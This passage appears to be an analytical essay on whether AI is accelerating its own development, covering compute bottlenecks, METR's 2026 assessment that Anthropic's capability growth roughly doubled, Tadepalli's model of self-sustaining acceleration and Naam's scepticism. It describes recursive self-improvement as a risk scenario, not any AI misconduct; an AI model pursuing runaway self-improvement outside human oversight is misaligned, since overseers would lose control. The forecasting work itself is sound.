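With r at 2, the claim would hold even if duplicated work and waiting for experiments reduced a millionfold increase in effort to 1/1,800 of its size. The limit would be 1/18 with r at 1.07. The claim therefore depends on both the returns to research and how badly a shortage of experimental compute would hold back so many researchers.

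Aschenbrenner agrees that this shortage is the most important bottleneck. He expects automated researchers to get around it by testing ideas at small scale, avoiding bugs and choosing better experiments. Colleagues told him that most projects could use 3 to 10 times less compute if researchers ran only valuable experiments and ran them correctly the first time.

Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling counterargument. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at leading laboratories, probably because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on other problems and don't know the laboratories' secret methods. That may partly explain why they contribute so little, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

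Epoch AI's Anson Ho puts the chance of 5 OOMs of software progress in one year at about 15%. He thinks higher estimates of the rate of past progress make an explosion more likely, but that compute bottlenecks will probably be strong.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the best outside evidence on whether AI has started to speed up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

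METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onwards as before (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x). The Indian Express reports that the analysis included several unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that including newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

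The result depends on how the analyst draws the trend. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4x. The 1.4x figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. METR's overall judgement was about 2x, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but considered this figure very uncertain and thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9.

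Staff mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company faster.

Suppose capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. At the old rates, physical compute added 0.7 OOMs a year and efficiency added 0.5, for a total of 1.2. A total 1.9 times as large would be 2.3 OOMs a year. If physical compute kept growing at the same rate, efficiency would have to add about 1.6 OOMs a year, more than three times its earlier rate. This figure includes post-training and any other unhobbling that raises benchmark scores, but it is only about a third of the pace Aschenbrenner imagined for fully automated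 research.

METR's result roughly fits the earlier stages of the forecast in *Situational Awareness*, though METR measured growth in capability, not the speed of work. *Situational Awareness* predicted that in 2026 and 2027 AI would act as an incomplete engineer that "speeds up work by 1.5x-2x". It predicted a speed-up of at least 3x in 2027 or 2028 and at least 10x a year later.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

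Even the people who saw the evidence disagreed about it, both within METR and at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related problem with a report that Anthropic published in August. The public version said AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

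Readers can be more confident in the benchmark result than in the explanation for it, because outsiders can compare Anthropic's released models on other tests. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

A company can double its rate of progress without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Anthropic's compute was also growing during the year METR studied, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the number of chips and staff stayed constant.

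Tadepalli's October 2026 model sets two conditions for the growth rates to continue. First, the computing power needed to run AI has to fall quickly enough, since this is what increases the number of automated researchers that a fixed supply of chips can run. Second, AI has to take over new kinds of research tasks quickly enough, or the remaining human work will limit progress. New abilities can't replace efficiency gains, because they spread the same computing power over more tasks.

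Tadepalli calculates a return for each condition, and both have to be above 1:

Efficiency returns = efficiency growth / staff growth = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Capability returns = shrinkage of human-only work / ((1 − σ) × staff growth) = 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The growth rates are yearly changes in natural logarithms, and σ (0.61) measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. The rate at which human-only work shrinks comes from METR's time horizons. It includes only the part of their growth that Tadepalli attributes to better methods.

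He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges.

| Which conditions hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of such an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the data come from a period when people did most of the research. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty, and knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, the two conditions never held together, while in the fastest fifth they did 85% of the time.

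The disagreement over efficiency therefore matters even more here than in the OOM count. If we put Ho's guess of 10x a year into the formula, the efficiency returns rise to 2.7. If we use only the gains that don't depend on scale, about 1.1x a year, they fall to 0.1. Ho's figure is for training and Tadepalli's condition is about the cost of running models, so these results only illustrate how sensitive the formula is to the efficiency estimate.

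The model also leaves out limits on experimental compute, which could stop an explosion even if both conditions held. But it assumes that people always do some of the research, and it doesn't separately account for AI with better research judgement than any human. Allowing for full automation and better judgement could make an explosion more likely.

Naam is much more sceptical. In September 2026, he estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do more and more research independently, but with diminishing returns unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough. Part of his case is that models still often fail at real research tasks, and that Anthropic's data on its own research showed no tasks that AI had completed entirely by itself.

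If Naam's estimate is on the same scale as Tadepalli's returns, it corresponds to a value of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the low end of Tadepalli's range. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that a runaway process has already begun. It is weaker evidence about later systems, because we can't infer from AI's failures at today's tasks how quickly it will learn to do them. Naam says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

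### How a constant rate can mislead

A count based on constant rates will be too high if inputs stop growing and too low if AI speeds up research. The following table shows the size of both errors over four years, starting with growth of 0.7 OOMs a year from physical compute and 0.5 from efficiency. In the slowdown scenarios, these rates fall to 0.15 and 0.25 after two years. In the acceleration scenarios, efficiency grows by 1.6 OOMs a year, as in the calculation from METR's result.

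| Scenario | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rates | 2.4 OOMs | 4.8 OOMs |
| Slowdown after two years | 2.4 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs |
| Acceleration for all four years | 4.6 OOMs | 9.2 OOMs |
| Acceleration for two years, then slowdown | 4.6 OOMs | 5.4 OOMs |

After four years, the highest and lowest totals differ by 6 OOMs, or a factor of a million. The last scenario ends close to the constant-rate total, but most of its growth comes in the first two years. A forecaster who assumed constant rates would predict the total nearly correctly but expect the most capable models almost two years too late.
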